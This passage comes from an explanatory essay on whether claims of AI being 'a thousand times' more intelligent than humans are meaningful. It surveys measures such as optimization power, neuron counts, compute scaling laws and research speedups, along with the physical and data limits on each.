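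A person might well score higher than a thermostat under either of two sensible reference machines, but there is much less reason to expect the ratio between the two scores to be the same under both. A claim that some system has 1,000 times the universal intelligence of a human is therefore incomplete without a specified reference machine, and choosing a different one could produce a very different multiple.

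### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a simpler measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It ranks all the possible outcomes of a task by preference and takes the fraction that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. A fraction of one half means the agent has shown one bit of optimization power, a quarter means two bits, and each further halving adds another.

Suppose that a delivery company has 2⁴⁰ possible schedules, or about a trillion. One system picks a schedule from the best millionth, which takes about 20 bits, and another picks one from the best billionth, which takes about 30. Ten more bits have made the target about a thousand times smaller. The improvement looks different depending on what we compare:

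| What we compare | First system | Second system | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization power | 20 bits | 30 bits | 1.5 |
| Random tries needed, on average, to do as well | About a million | About a billion | About 1,000 |
| Daily cost of the schedule (invented) | $1,000 | $990 | 0.99 |

The second system is one and a half times as intelligent as the first if we count bits and a thousand times as intelligent if we count random tries, and the definition doesn't settle which to use. Bits are useful because they add up when an agent makes several independent choices. The number of tries measures how hard it would be to match the result by luck. The company wants to know how much money it will save, and it can't work that out from either measure, because both are based on a ranking of outcomes, and the first and second may be almost equally good.

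The task also limits optimization power. Picking the single best of a trillion possible schedules takes 40 bits, so no system can have more than twice the first system's optimization power on this task. Having 1,000 times the first system's power would take 20,000 bits, which requires a task with at least 10⁶⁰²⁰ possible outcomes.

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon divide optimization power by the resources used. This is sensible, because a system that finds a good schedule in a minute seems more intelligent than one that needs a year. But suppose the 20-bit system took one hour and the 30-bit system took two. The 20-bit system is then more intelligent, because it achieved 20 bits an hour and the other only 15. If we divide the number of random tries by the time instead, the 30-bit system is about 500 times as intelligent. The choice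 between bits and random tries, which earlier affected only the size of the gap, now determines which system ranks higher.

Dividing by resources can also make a program's score depend on how long it runs. A program that guesses at random and keeps its best guess gains about one bit each time it doubles the number of guesses. Its bits per guess therefore fall the longer it runs, although its method never changes. Anyone using such a measure must decide whether to count time, energy, money or data as the resource.

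### Learning efficiency and ordinal numbers

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from what it has seen. He argues that skill alone is not evidence of intelligence, because designers can build it in or produce it with enormous amounts of practice.

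This definition does allow one system to be described as many times as intelligent as another. If a child needs 100 hours to learn a game and a machine with the same prior knowledge needs six minutes of play, the machine is 1,000 times as efficient at learning that game. But every task requires a minimum amount of information. If a child can learn a new word from three examples, a machine can be at most three times as efficient, because it needs at least one example. The limit on the multiple is therefore lowest for tasks that people already learn quickly.

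In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) represents intelligence with ordinals, which continue counting past infinity, instead of ordinary numbers. The ordinal ω comes after all the whole numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and, much later, ω × 2 and ω². A short computer program can describe each of these, but getting from one group to the next takes a new idea. Alexander imagines an agent cut off from the world, with unlimited time to work out which programs describe ordinals. Its intelligence is the smallest ordinal larger than all those it recognises.

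On this scale, intelligence can increase forever without reaching every level. The series 1, 2, 3 and so on never reaches ω, the first infinite level, so a master machine could design better and better machines forever while each remained below ω. Calling a machine "a thousand times" more intelligent is also of little use, because no finite multiple of a finite level is infinite.

Alexander uses the scale to argue against an intelligence explosion. He proves that if one agent knows another's code and knows that everything the other believes is true, the first ranks higher, because it can work out which ordinals the second recognises and then describe one larger than all of them. A machine that designs another would presumably know its code and want it to believe only truths, so the designer would always rank above its creation. Alexander also shows, without relying on his measure, that a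 chain of machines can't continue for ever if each knows the next one's code and knows that its beliefs are true. He allows an exception if two machines each write half of a third and keep their halves secret from each other, in which case the third might be more intelligent than either.

The proof is sound, but its conditions don't match how people build AI. A company that trains a language model has the model's complete code but no guarantee that what the model believes is true. The measure also ignores time, so a designer that outranks its creation when given unlimited time to think could still lose to it in every contest that ends within a century. Stockfish's developers can read every line of its code, and it still beats them at chess. Alexander himself concludes only that an explosion is "not a foregone conclusion", and the argument supports little more than that.

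### A threshold without a multiple

Genewein and colleagues borrow the idea of a continuum from Legg and Hutter but define ASI by what it can outperform, without calculating scores. As a minimum, they suggest a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The system would have to do this in a tenth of the time or less, on virtually all tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, doesn't qualify because it is superhuman in only one field.

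The imaginary experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Without a limit like this, they could match any ASI by building one of their own and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining an ASI as a system whose performance would be no different if a large group of humans were added to it. They rejected this definition, partly because it might be much harder to meet if people can use AI to extend their own abilities.

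Their threshold still uses numbers, but of people and years. The system would have to do better in one year than 10,000 experts working for ten years, which is 100,000 expert-years of work. We could call it 100,000 times as productive as one expert or ten times as fast as the group. Neither figure measures its intelligence, and the first assumes that 10,000 people achieve 10,000 times as much as one, which large organisations rarely do. The definition also allows a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so a system could reach the threshold through sheer numbers.

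The comparison with experts assembled in 2010 cannot be run directly. A practical substitute would be to pick problems that whole research fields tried and failed to solve during the 2010s and count how many a system could solve within a year. Success on a few would show that the system was strong in those fields, but the threshold requires success on almost everything. The test would therefore need a long and varied list of problems that the system's developers had not chosen.

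### How much room there is above humans

AI can become far more intelligent than humans only if there is enough room for improvement above human level. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers a world consisting only of games of noughts and crosses. A perfect strategy is easy to learn, and an agent who knows it can't be outplayed. Faster computers would let the inhabitants play more games, but not play them better. In chess, perfect play is much further off because no computer can search every game to its end, so players could keep improving for a very long time.

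Whether such improvement looks explosive depends on the scale. Hutter imagines a program whose intelligence I rises steadily towards a maximum of 1. If we measure it by 1/(1 − I) instead, the same program's score goes to infinity at a finite date. A rise from 0.9 to 0.999 is a gain of 11 per cent on the first scale but a hundredfold gain on the second, from 10 to 1,000. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible, since a program at 0.999 is only slightly better than one at 0.9.

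That is true if we count successes, but the second scale is the reciprocal of the share of failures. An airline that completes 99.9 per cent of its flights safely is a hundred times less likely to have a disaster on any given flight than one that completes 90 per cent, though it would still be far too dangerous to use. So even with a ceiling on success, there can be a lot of room for improvement wherever rare failures do serious harm. Hutter makes a related point about competition, that near the maximum a tiny advantage might decide who survives or holds power, as a fraction of a second decides a race.

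Hutter doubts that humans are anywhere near the maximum intelligence possible in the real world. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more than worms, and he sees no good reason why the series should end with us. He can't rule out that we are near the maximum, though, because behaviour that looks irrational often makes sense once we understand the person's goal, so we may achieve our goals better than it seems.

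The sceptics' case is stronger for some fields than for the whole world. Adults can't improve much at noughts and crosses, at reading clearly printed text or at adding two-digit numbers correctly. In other fields, people have come close to the limit by using tools. In 2006 mathematicians proved that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. A more intelligent planner might have found it sooner but could not have found a shorter one. If a company's delivery routes are already within 2 per cent of the shortest possible, a more intelligent planner can't shorten them by more than 2 per cent, but might find a way to make the deliveries unnecessary.

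Ceilings on single tasks don't add up to a ceiling on intelligence, because someone with a practical goal, unlike a chess player, can choose another method. The horse-drawn coach was near its limit in the 1830s, but the railway made that limit irrelevant to most travellers.

### Search, data and physics

Computational complexity is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. The rate of growth determines how much larger a problem a more powerful computer can solve. Checking every combination of 50 yes-or-no choices means examining about 10¹⁵ cases, and each additional choice doubles the work. A computer 1,000 times as powerful could handle about 60 choices in the same time, a fifth more. For a problem whose work grows with the cube of its size, the same computer could handle ten times the size.

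These calculations assume the best known method for the worst cases, or no clever method at all. That can be misleading, since the route through 85,900 points was found even though checking every possible route would have been hopeless. Genewein and colleagues observe that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computation than the worst case requires. They list complexity among the fundamental limits on ASI but don't think we can use it to identify which particular achievements are impossible. An ASI might design excellent drugs even if it couldn't solve every hard problem exactly.

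The limits on learning from data are harder to avoid. It takes roughly 10,000 tosses to tell, with moderate confidence, a fair coin from one that lands heads 51 per cent of the time. A more intelligent observer couldn't do it with 100, because 100 tosses don't contain enough information. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of observations, so 1,000 times as much data gives an estimate about 32 times as precise. The same arithmetic applies to drug trials and opinion polls. A better scientist can design an experiment that yields more information per observation, and might be able to examine the coin's shape instead of tossing it, but can't extract more information from the results than they contain.

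Hutter applies this to a mind that speeds up while its surroundings do not. It has more time to think about each observation, so its decisions should improve, but from its point of view the world has slowed down and new information is scarce. There may be a limit to how much thinking can achieve with so little information. This limit would apply to how good its decisions can eventually be, which is a separate question from how much waiting for experiments slows progress.

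Physics sets the most distant limits. Landauer's limit says that erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer that used as much power as a human brain, about 20 watts, could therefore erase some 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. On Kurzweil's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, that is 700,000 erasures per calculation. Even if each calculation needed 1,000 erasures, physics would allow 700 times as many calculations at the same power, and a data centre can use millions of times as much power. Other laws limit the speed of signals and the amount of information that fits into a given space. Hutter thinks that physics will probably prevent infinite intelligence but that today's computers are extremely far from its limits. How much intelligence more computation would add depends on the limits set by the problems and the data.

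### Prediction in a chaotic world

In a chaotic system, small errors in what we know about the present grow into large errors about the future. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every two days, instruments 1,000 times as precise would allow only ten more doublings, or 20 more days, before the forecast became useless. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that such limits on prediction also limit intelligence, because beyond a certain horizon more computing power does not help with decisions.

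The limit may still be further away than people think. Meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) ran an AI model on past weather and adjusted its starting conditions until its forecasts were as accurate as possible. Those forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. The adjustment requires knowing how the weather turned out, so it can't be used to predict next month's weather. But the result suggests that imperfect knowledge of the atmosphere's current state may account for much of the two-week limit.

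Kaj Sotala makes the general version of this reply in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). He accepts that the limits are real but sees no reason to think humans are close to them. His evidence is that some people predict much better than others. In a forecasting contest that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran for US intelligence, the best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. The superforecasters also did better than professional analysts with access to classified information, although most had no special knowledge of the subjects.

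A threefold longer horizon is a large advantage, but far less than a factor of 1,000, which would extend the superforecasters' 300 days to about 800 years. In Tetlock's earlier research, highly educated experts did no better at long-term political forecasting than untrained newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasting was impossible. They argued that no one could have foreseen the course of the twentieth century, because it depended on whether the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao were male.

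Sotala also reviews research on which professions produce real experts. Weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges become very good, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts often do not. Quick, clear feedback seems to explain much of the difference. This supports his argument in fields where an AI can practise in an accurate simulation or learn from millions of past cases. It helps much less in politics, where each situation is partly new and an AI, like a person, may get feedback years later or never.

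Recent contests between AI and people are a more direct test. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from its ForecastBench contest, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Superforecasters scored 0.081. The best AI model tested, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, compared with 0.131 for GPT-4, which was two years older. The institute estimated that if the trend continued, AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from the end of 2025 to the beginning of 2028. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants in a tournament on the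 forecasting site Metaculus. Both results are about a year old, and AI models have improved considerably since then.

The contests show that machines have been approaching the best humans, but not how far the best humans could be surpassed. A superforecaster's score of 0.081 could fall to zero only if every event were predictable from information available at the time. If the events depended partly on chance, the lowest achievable score is higher. Someone who correctly gave each event a 9 per cent chance would average about 0.082, and no forecaster with the same information could do better. It is impossible to tell from the score alone whether superforecasters are missing something or are already near that minimum.

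Further results from the same contests could help show whether people are close to the limit on such questions. They probably are if AI systems overtake the superforecasters but then stay just below their score for years, despite much more computing power and access to the same news. If the AI systems' scores keep falling, the limit is further away. A fall from 0.08 to 0.04 would mean that at least half of the human forecasters' squared error was avoidable, though it would still be only a twofold improvement.

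## Speed, numbers, neurons and computing power as measures

Speed, number of copies, neurons and computing power all have a true zero, so one system can have 1,000 times as much of each as another. Many of the largest claims about machine intelligence are based on these quantities. Whether having 1,000 times as much makes a system 1,000 times as intelligent depends on what the extra speed or computing power lets it do, which researchers have measured in a few fields.

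### Speed

Bostrom made the best-known comparison in *Superintelligence*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. That is ten million times as fast, or seven orders of magnitude. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million metres a second, 2.5 million times as fast.

Neither figure is a speed of thought, because a processor core does only a few simple operations per cycle, while billions of neurons work at once. If a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, as Kurzweil estimates, a single core doing one calculation per cycle would need 5 million seconds, or 58 days, to match one second of brain activity, even though the core is ten million times as fast as a neuron. Data centres close the gap by running huge numbers of processors in parallel, and their speed depends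 heavily on how quickly the processors can exchange data.

A fairer comparison counts steps that must happen one after another. People can recognise a face in about half a second. A neuron can fire at most 100 times in that time, so recognition can't require a chain of much more than 100 firings. A language model with 100 layers also goes through 100 successive steps for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. At 100 tokens a second, it takes 10,000 steps a second, which is 50 times a neuron's peak rate, so the gap is less than two orders of magnitude rather than seven.

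Language models already write and read much faster than people. People speak at about 150 words a minute and read silently at about 240. A model that writes 100 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a large commercial model, produces about 4,500 words a minute, which is 30 times as fast as people speak and 19 times as fast as they read. Specialised chips can run some models at over 1,000 tokens a second, about 300 times the speed of speech. The gap in reading is larger. Genewein and colleagues note that today's models can take in several books in seconds. A model that reads two 100,000-word books in ten seconds is 5,000 times as fast as a person.

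A model that writes quickly can still be slow to answer, because many models now write long notes before they reply. Suppose a model writes 30,000 words of notes on a problem that a good student solves in ten minutes. At 75 words a second, the model takes almost seven minutes, so it is only 1.5 times as fast as the student.

Loosemore and Goertzel base most of their case on speed rather than depth of thought, because depth may have limits that nobody yet understands. Neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond, and Loosemore and Goertzel call a 1,000-fold speed-up from moving the same design to silicon a conservative estimate. An AGI that couldn't improve its own software could still reach 1,000H by designing faster hardware. But the 1,000-fold figure, like Bostrom's, comes from the speed of components. It would apply to a machine that copied the brain's design, and current AI systems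 don't copy it.

A mind that runs 1,000 times as fast does 1,000 times as much thinking in the same period. That multiple is real for any task the mind could have finished at its original speed, but on other tasks, speed may add nothing. Vinge asked in his 1993 essay whether a dog's mind, sped up until it had lived a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. If it wouldn't, dogs and humans differ in depth of thought, which a ratio of speeds can't measure.

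### Copies

A company that has just trained a model has enough hardware to run many copies of it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about three times as much computation per token as writing. Suppose a company spends 100 days training a model on 15 trillion tokens. In the next 100 days, the same hardware could write 45 trillion tokens, or about 5.2 million a second. That is enough for 52,000 copies, each writing 100 tokens a second. Together they would produce as many words as 1.6 million people talking without a break. The real number would be lower, perhaps several times lower, because writing uses the hardware less efficiently than training does.

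The number of copies could grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trends of the last decade continued for another ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion. Someone who can run one copy of a system today could then run ten billion, which is more than the number of people alive. This assumes that the system stays the same size and that the new computing power goes into running it. Better systems may need much more computing power per copy, and developers may use much of the increase for research.

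Genewein and colleagues point out that running more copies of a system doesn't make any one of them more intelligent, but a large organisation of copies might achieve far more than one. Loosemore and Goertzel regard copying as one of the main mechanisms of an intelligence explosion. Every human expert has to learn a field from the beginning, whereas an AGI that had become a world expert could be copied to make an entire community of experts within a day. They doubt that the need to communicate would hold such a community back, because research divides into many separate problems.

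How much a thousand copies would add depends on the task. If each copy had an independent 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, 100 copies would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 1,000 copies would be almost certain to succeed. In practice, copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues had a model try repeatedly to fix real software faults. It fixed 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250, so the odds of a fix rose about sevenfold for 250 times as many attempts. If every attempt had had an independent 15.9 per cent chance of success, 250 attempts per fault would have fixed practically all of them. The study also relied on automatic tests to identify the successful attempts, and most research problems have no such test.

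Human researchers duplicate one another's work too. Economists often assume that research output grows with the number of researchers raised to some power below one. With a power of 0.5, a thousand researchers produce 32 times as much as one, and with a power of 0.75 they produce 178 times as much. Nobody has measured the power well, and it may differ for AI systems. Copies of one model could immediately share everything they learn, and a single manager could talk to all of them, which would avoid much of the coordination work that large organisations need. But human organisations benefit from having members who know different things. Genewein and colleagues think that groups of AI agents today gain mostly from working in parallel and little from specialising. They leave open whether a large group of near-identical models can achieve more together than the total of what its members could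 achieve separately.

Adding more people also does not always make up for lower individual skill. In 1999 more than 50,000 people, advised by strong young players, voted on moves in a chess game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. They had a day for each move and gave him a hard game, but he won.

### Neurons

Neuron counts give Chalmers's mouse comparison a number. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolve brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and estimate the number of neurons by counting nuclei in samples. They found about 71 million neurons in a mouse's brain and 86 billion in a human's, a ratio of about 1,200. By this measure, a machine as far above us as we are above mice would be at about 1,200H, close to the upper figure in Loosemore and Goertzel's essay.

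The agreement doesn't survive a look at other animals:

| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Human count divided by this | Neurons in the cortex | Human count divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 71 million | about 1,200 | 13.7 million | about 1,200 |
| Chimpanzee | about 28 billion | about 3 | 6–7 billion | about 2.5 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 | 16.3 billion | 1 |
| African elephant | 257 billion | about 0.3 | 5.6 billion | about 2.9 |

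If intelligence were proportional to the number of neurons in the whole brain, an elephant would be three times as intelligent as a person. Almost 98 per cent of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, so we could count only those in the cortex, where most reasoning takes place. That puts humans above elephants, but the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice as many as we do. If we keep adjusting the count until humans come first, we are no longer using it to measure intelligence.

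Humans have only about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, yet Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the gap between the two species with a Nobel Prize count of 77 to none. Either a factor of three can matter enormously, or most of the difference lies in how brains are organised and in what people learn from one another. In both cases, knowing that a machine had 1,200 times as many neurons as a human would help little in predicting how it would compare with us.

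For AI systems, the nearest equivalent is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. People often compare parameters with the connections between neurons. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, 100 times the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter model. Yet such models store far more facts than any person knows. Counting parts may help compare systems with the same kind of design, but it doesn't provide a common scale for brains and computers.

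### Effective compute and the factor of 33 million

Genewein and colleagues arrive at their estimate of tenfold annual growth in effective compute by multiplying three trends:

- A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, as it has for six decades.
- Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade.
- Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a fixed result to about a third each year.

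The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. A model with ten times the effective compute of another isn't necessarily ten times better at anything. If intelligence were proportional to effective compute, AI would go from 1H to 1,000H in three years on present trends, even without recursive self-improvement.

Multiplying the trends also assumes that they are independent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* examines how far computing power and algorithms are causally linked. Some new methods save little computing power on small models and a great deal on large ones. If much algorithmic progress is of this kind, it would slow whenever hardware growth did, and the estimate of ten would fall by more than the slower hardware growth alone would imply.

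Thorstad argues against the idea that intelligence is proportional to hardware. The best computer chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, or 25 doublings in 50 years. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He argues that anyone who accepts the figure must say what "intelligence" means in it. They must also explain why such gains should bring equal gains in the ability to design AI, or why a machine only a thousand times more intelligent than a person should have great power.

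The argument is effective against anyone who infers intelligence directly from hardware improvements. It is less decisive than it looks, because the computers of 1972 had next to no general intelligence. If one of them had a hundred-millionth of a person's intelligence, a 33-million-fold gain would bring it to a third of the human level, which is not an absurd description of computers in 2022. But that fraction is invented and nobody has a way to measure the real one, so the demand for an explanation still stands.

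### What more computing power has bought

Thorstad believes intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. His main evidence comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), in which Thompson, Ge and Manso collected records of computing power and performance in five fields, some going back to the 1950s, and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

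| Field | Measure | Gain for ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | Temperature error | 0.33 °F less | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration at BP | Share of exploratory wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

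In each field, computing power had to grow exponentially for performance to improve at a steady rate. The US weather service's computing power increased almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The average error in its temperature forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017.

The evidence is uneven. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding reported their computing power in enough detail to use. For oil drilling, Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies but had usable data only for BP. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase, that would add 228 points to its drilling success rate. Thompson and colleagues also estimate that harder drilling, as the easy wells ran out, took 14 points a year off the rate. A success rate can't rise or fall by more than 100 points, so the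 gain for each tenfold increase can't have stayed at 43 points over the whole range.

Software also improved over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from computing power. Thompson and colleagues cite a study concluding that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level. Their figure of 242 points may therefore include some gain from better software. It is probably close, though, because the designers of Deep Blue expected about 200 points from a tenfold faster machine.

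### Whether the gains are really linear

The gains look linear partly because the Elo scale is logarithmic. A steady gain in points is an exponential gain in odds. An extra 242 points multiplies a player's odds by about four. A chess program with 1,000 times the computing power gains 726 points, which gives it odds of about 65 to 1 against its former self.

This reply doesn't work for the other fields. Weather errors are measured in degrees, an ordinary physical unit, and the gains still come slowly. Measuring how far ahead forecasters can see doesn't help either. By the fitted lines, forecasting seven days ahead instead of three, with the same error of 5 °F, takes about a million times as much computing power.

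Thorstad concludes that if intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing power, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. This is true if intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing power, but not if it grows with a fractional power of it, such as the square root. In the square-root case, computing power that grew tenfold a year would multiply intelligence by about 3.2 each year and by 1,000 in six years. Both relationships show diminishing returns, but only the logarithmic one rules out a thousandfold gain on present trends.

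He also challenged defenders of the singularity hypothesis to name a plausible measure on which performance had grown exponentially, and wrote that nobody had. METR has since published one, the time horizon, which rose about 200-fold in the three years from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it rose 1,000-fold over the same period, so the time horizon grew roughly as compute to the power of three-quarters. The estimate is rough because the companies don't publish what went into these models, and METR's tasks are mostly in software. Still, it suggests that performance in software grows with compute more as it does in chess than in weather forecasting.

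### Scaling laws

Scaling laws describe how language models improve with more computing power, data and parameters. The usual measure is the loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token in a text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that loss fell along a smooth curve as computing power grew. Several AI companies became convinced by this curve that they could build much better models simply by making them larger.

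The improvement is reliable but requires very large increases in computing power. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that, on OpenAI's curve, halving the loss took a million times as much computing power. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, it grows with the twentieth root of computing power, so a thousandfold gain would take 10⁶⁰ times as much.

That figure depends on measuring loss from zero, which no model can reach because text isn't perfectly predictable. In 2022 a DeepMind team fitted a curve with a floor under the loss. By their estimates, halving the loss above the floor takes only about 90 times as much computing power. Forethought treats this later work as even worse news because the total loss flattens out as models grow, but a floor would produce that flattening. Cutting the loss above the floor a thousandfold would still take between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ times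 as much computing power, or almost twenty years of tenfold annual growth.

A small fall in loss can also make a large difference to what a model can do, so although loss has a unit and a zero, it is a poor guide to how much an improvement matters. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. On OpenAI's curve, each step would cut the loss by only about a fifth, yet anyone who used the models could see the improvement. In the same research, loss fell somewhat faster with the number of parameters than with computing power, but still very slowly. If brains followed that rule, a human brain, with three times as many parts as a chimpanzee's, would have a loss only 8 per cent lower.

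Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On this view, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so exponential growth in effective compute produces linear growth in intelligence. He still expects enormous effects because he thinks the economic and social value of each added unit of intelligence rises faster than exponentially. Forethought similarly allows that AI's real-world impact may grow much faster than the technical measures.

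Since 2024, developers have scaled AI with larger models and more text, and also by training models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers and letting them reason for longer before they reply. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have begun to use as much computing power as the original training on text, or more. The returns resemble those from earlier scaling. In OpenAI's results for o1, its first reasoning model, accuracy on a hard school mathematics contest rose in a straight line as the computing power used for either training or answering grew exponentially.

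The price of matching results that AI has already achieved falls quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023, and another that puts the average fall at thirteenfold. Competition between sellers explains part of this. A company can pay steeply rising sums for each new advance while last year's best performance becomes much cheaper. A forecaster who looks only at prices will therefore see much faster progress than one who looks at the best performance available.

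The inputs may not keep growing at the same rate. Genewein and colleagues find it credible that effective compute will grow another thousandfold by the end of the decade, but they also cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out before then, which would make developers more dependent on model-generated data. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, expects growth in model size to slow sooner. He says the largest models grew tenfold between 2025 and 2026, but expects the next tenfold increase to take two years and the one after that four. He thinks each increase might yield roughly as much progress as the last, in which case the gains from size would come at half the recent pace until 2028 and a quarter of it from then until 2032. A better algorithm, such as one that lets a model keep learning after its release, could prevent this slowdown.

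## How much AI multiplies research output

If 100H means making discoveries at a hundred times the human rate, part of the claim can already be tested, because AI now does a good deal of research work and people can measure how much faster that work goes. Most of the published measurements are of software and AI research. The results range from a slowdown of nearly a fifth to a gain of more than a hundredfold, largely because the studies measure different things.

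### What to count

The number of papers is a weak measure of research output, because a program that drafts a paper in an hour raises the count whether or not anyone learns more. Lines of code have the same weakness. In a 2025 trial by METR, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they were allowed to use AI as they did on similar tasks without it.

Timing the tasks is better, though it can still mislead. In a survey of people who use AI tools at work, METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in value to a person's team or managers. If an AI draws a chart in one minute that would have taken a researcher two hours, the speed-up is 120-fold. But the research gains very little if nobody would have spent two hours on that chart.

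Benchmark scores have a different problem, which is that AI could get much better at narrow capabilities, such as optimising a piece of training code, without getting much better at broad ones that matter across the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these two kinds of capability.

One fairer way to measure research output is to compare it with past progress, regardless of how many papers or lines of code the work produced. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 over the following seven years. At a hundred times that pace, the same improvement would take 26 days if new gains were no harder to find than the old ones.

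It doesn't show what caused the speedup, however, since a company can also go faster by hiring people or buying computers. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of their technical advances AI produced.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to research. If a share s of the working time cannot get any shorter, and the rest of the work goes k times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

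S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose s, the share of a project's original time that AI cannot shorten, is a tenth. If AI does the rest of the work ten times as fast, the whole project goes 5.3 times as fast. If it does the rest a hundred times as fast, the gain is 9.2, and at a thousand times it is 9.9, but it never reaches ten. A gain of 100 requires s to be below 1 per cent, and a gain of 1,000 requires it to be below 0.1 per cent. In a project that used to take a year, nine hours of unavoidable waiting would prevent a gain of 1,000.

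A training run for an AI model can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). A one-year project that ends with a three-month run can go at most four times as fast, unless the run itself gets shorter. Developers might avoid some of the waiting by training more efficiently or by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

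People are another source of delay. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes an Anthropic finding that its Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Making Claude infinitely fast would therefore let those sessions finish only 1.25 times as fast, while removing the waiting would let them finish five times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues expect this to push companies into handing over more and more decisions to AI, because the more steps they automate, the more output they lose by waiting for people to do the rest.

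The main reason not to treat Amdahl's limit as permanent is that s, the share of the work that AI doesn't speed up, depends on how people currently organise the work. When everything else is nearly instant, cutting s from 2 per cent to 1 per cent doubles the overall speed, so there is a strong incentive to keep cutting. Researchers can also change the work, for example by simulating an experiment instead of running it. Still, OpenAI expects hard-to-automate tasks to take up more of its researchers' time and perhaps to limit progress (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). Chan and colleagues found no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

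### Single tasks and software

The largest measured gain on a single research task comes from Anthropic, which asks a model to speed up code that trains a small language model. By April 2026, its best model had made the code run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

The figure of 52 measures the code's speedup and doesn't directly measure how fast the researcher works. Comparing the AI with a person as researchers would require knowing how long the person would take to reach the same speedup. If each further fourfold gain took another four to eight hours, a person would reach 52 in about 11 to 23 hours, though later gains are usually harder to find. The result also doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its products 52 times as fast, because engineers have already spent years optimising the code that trains them.

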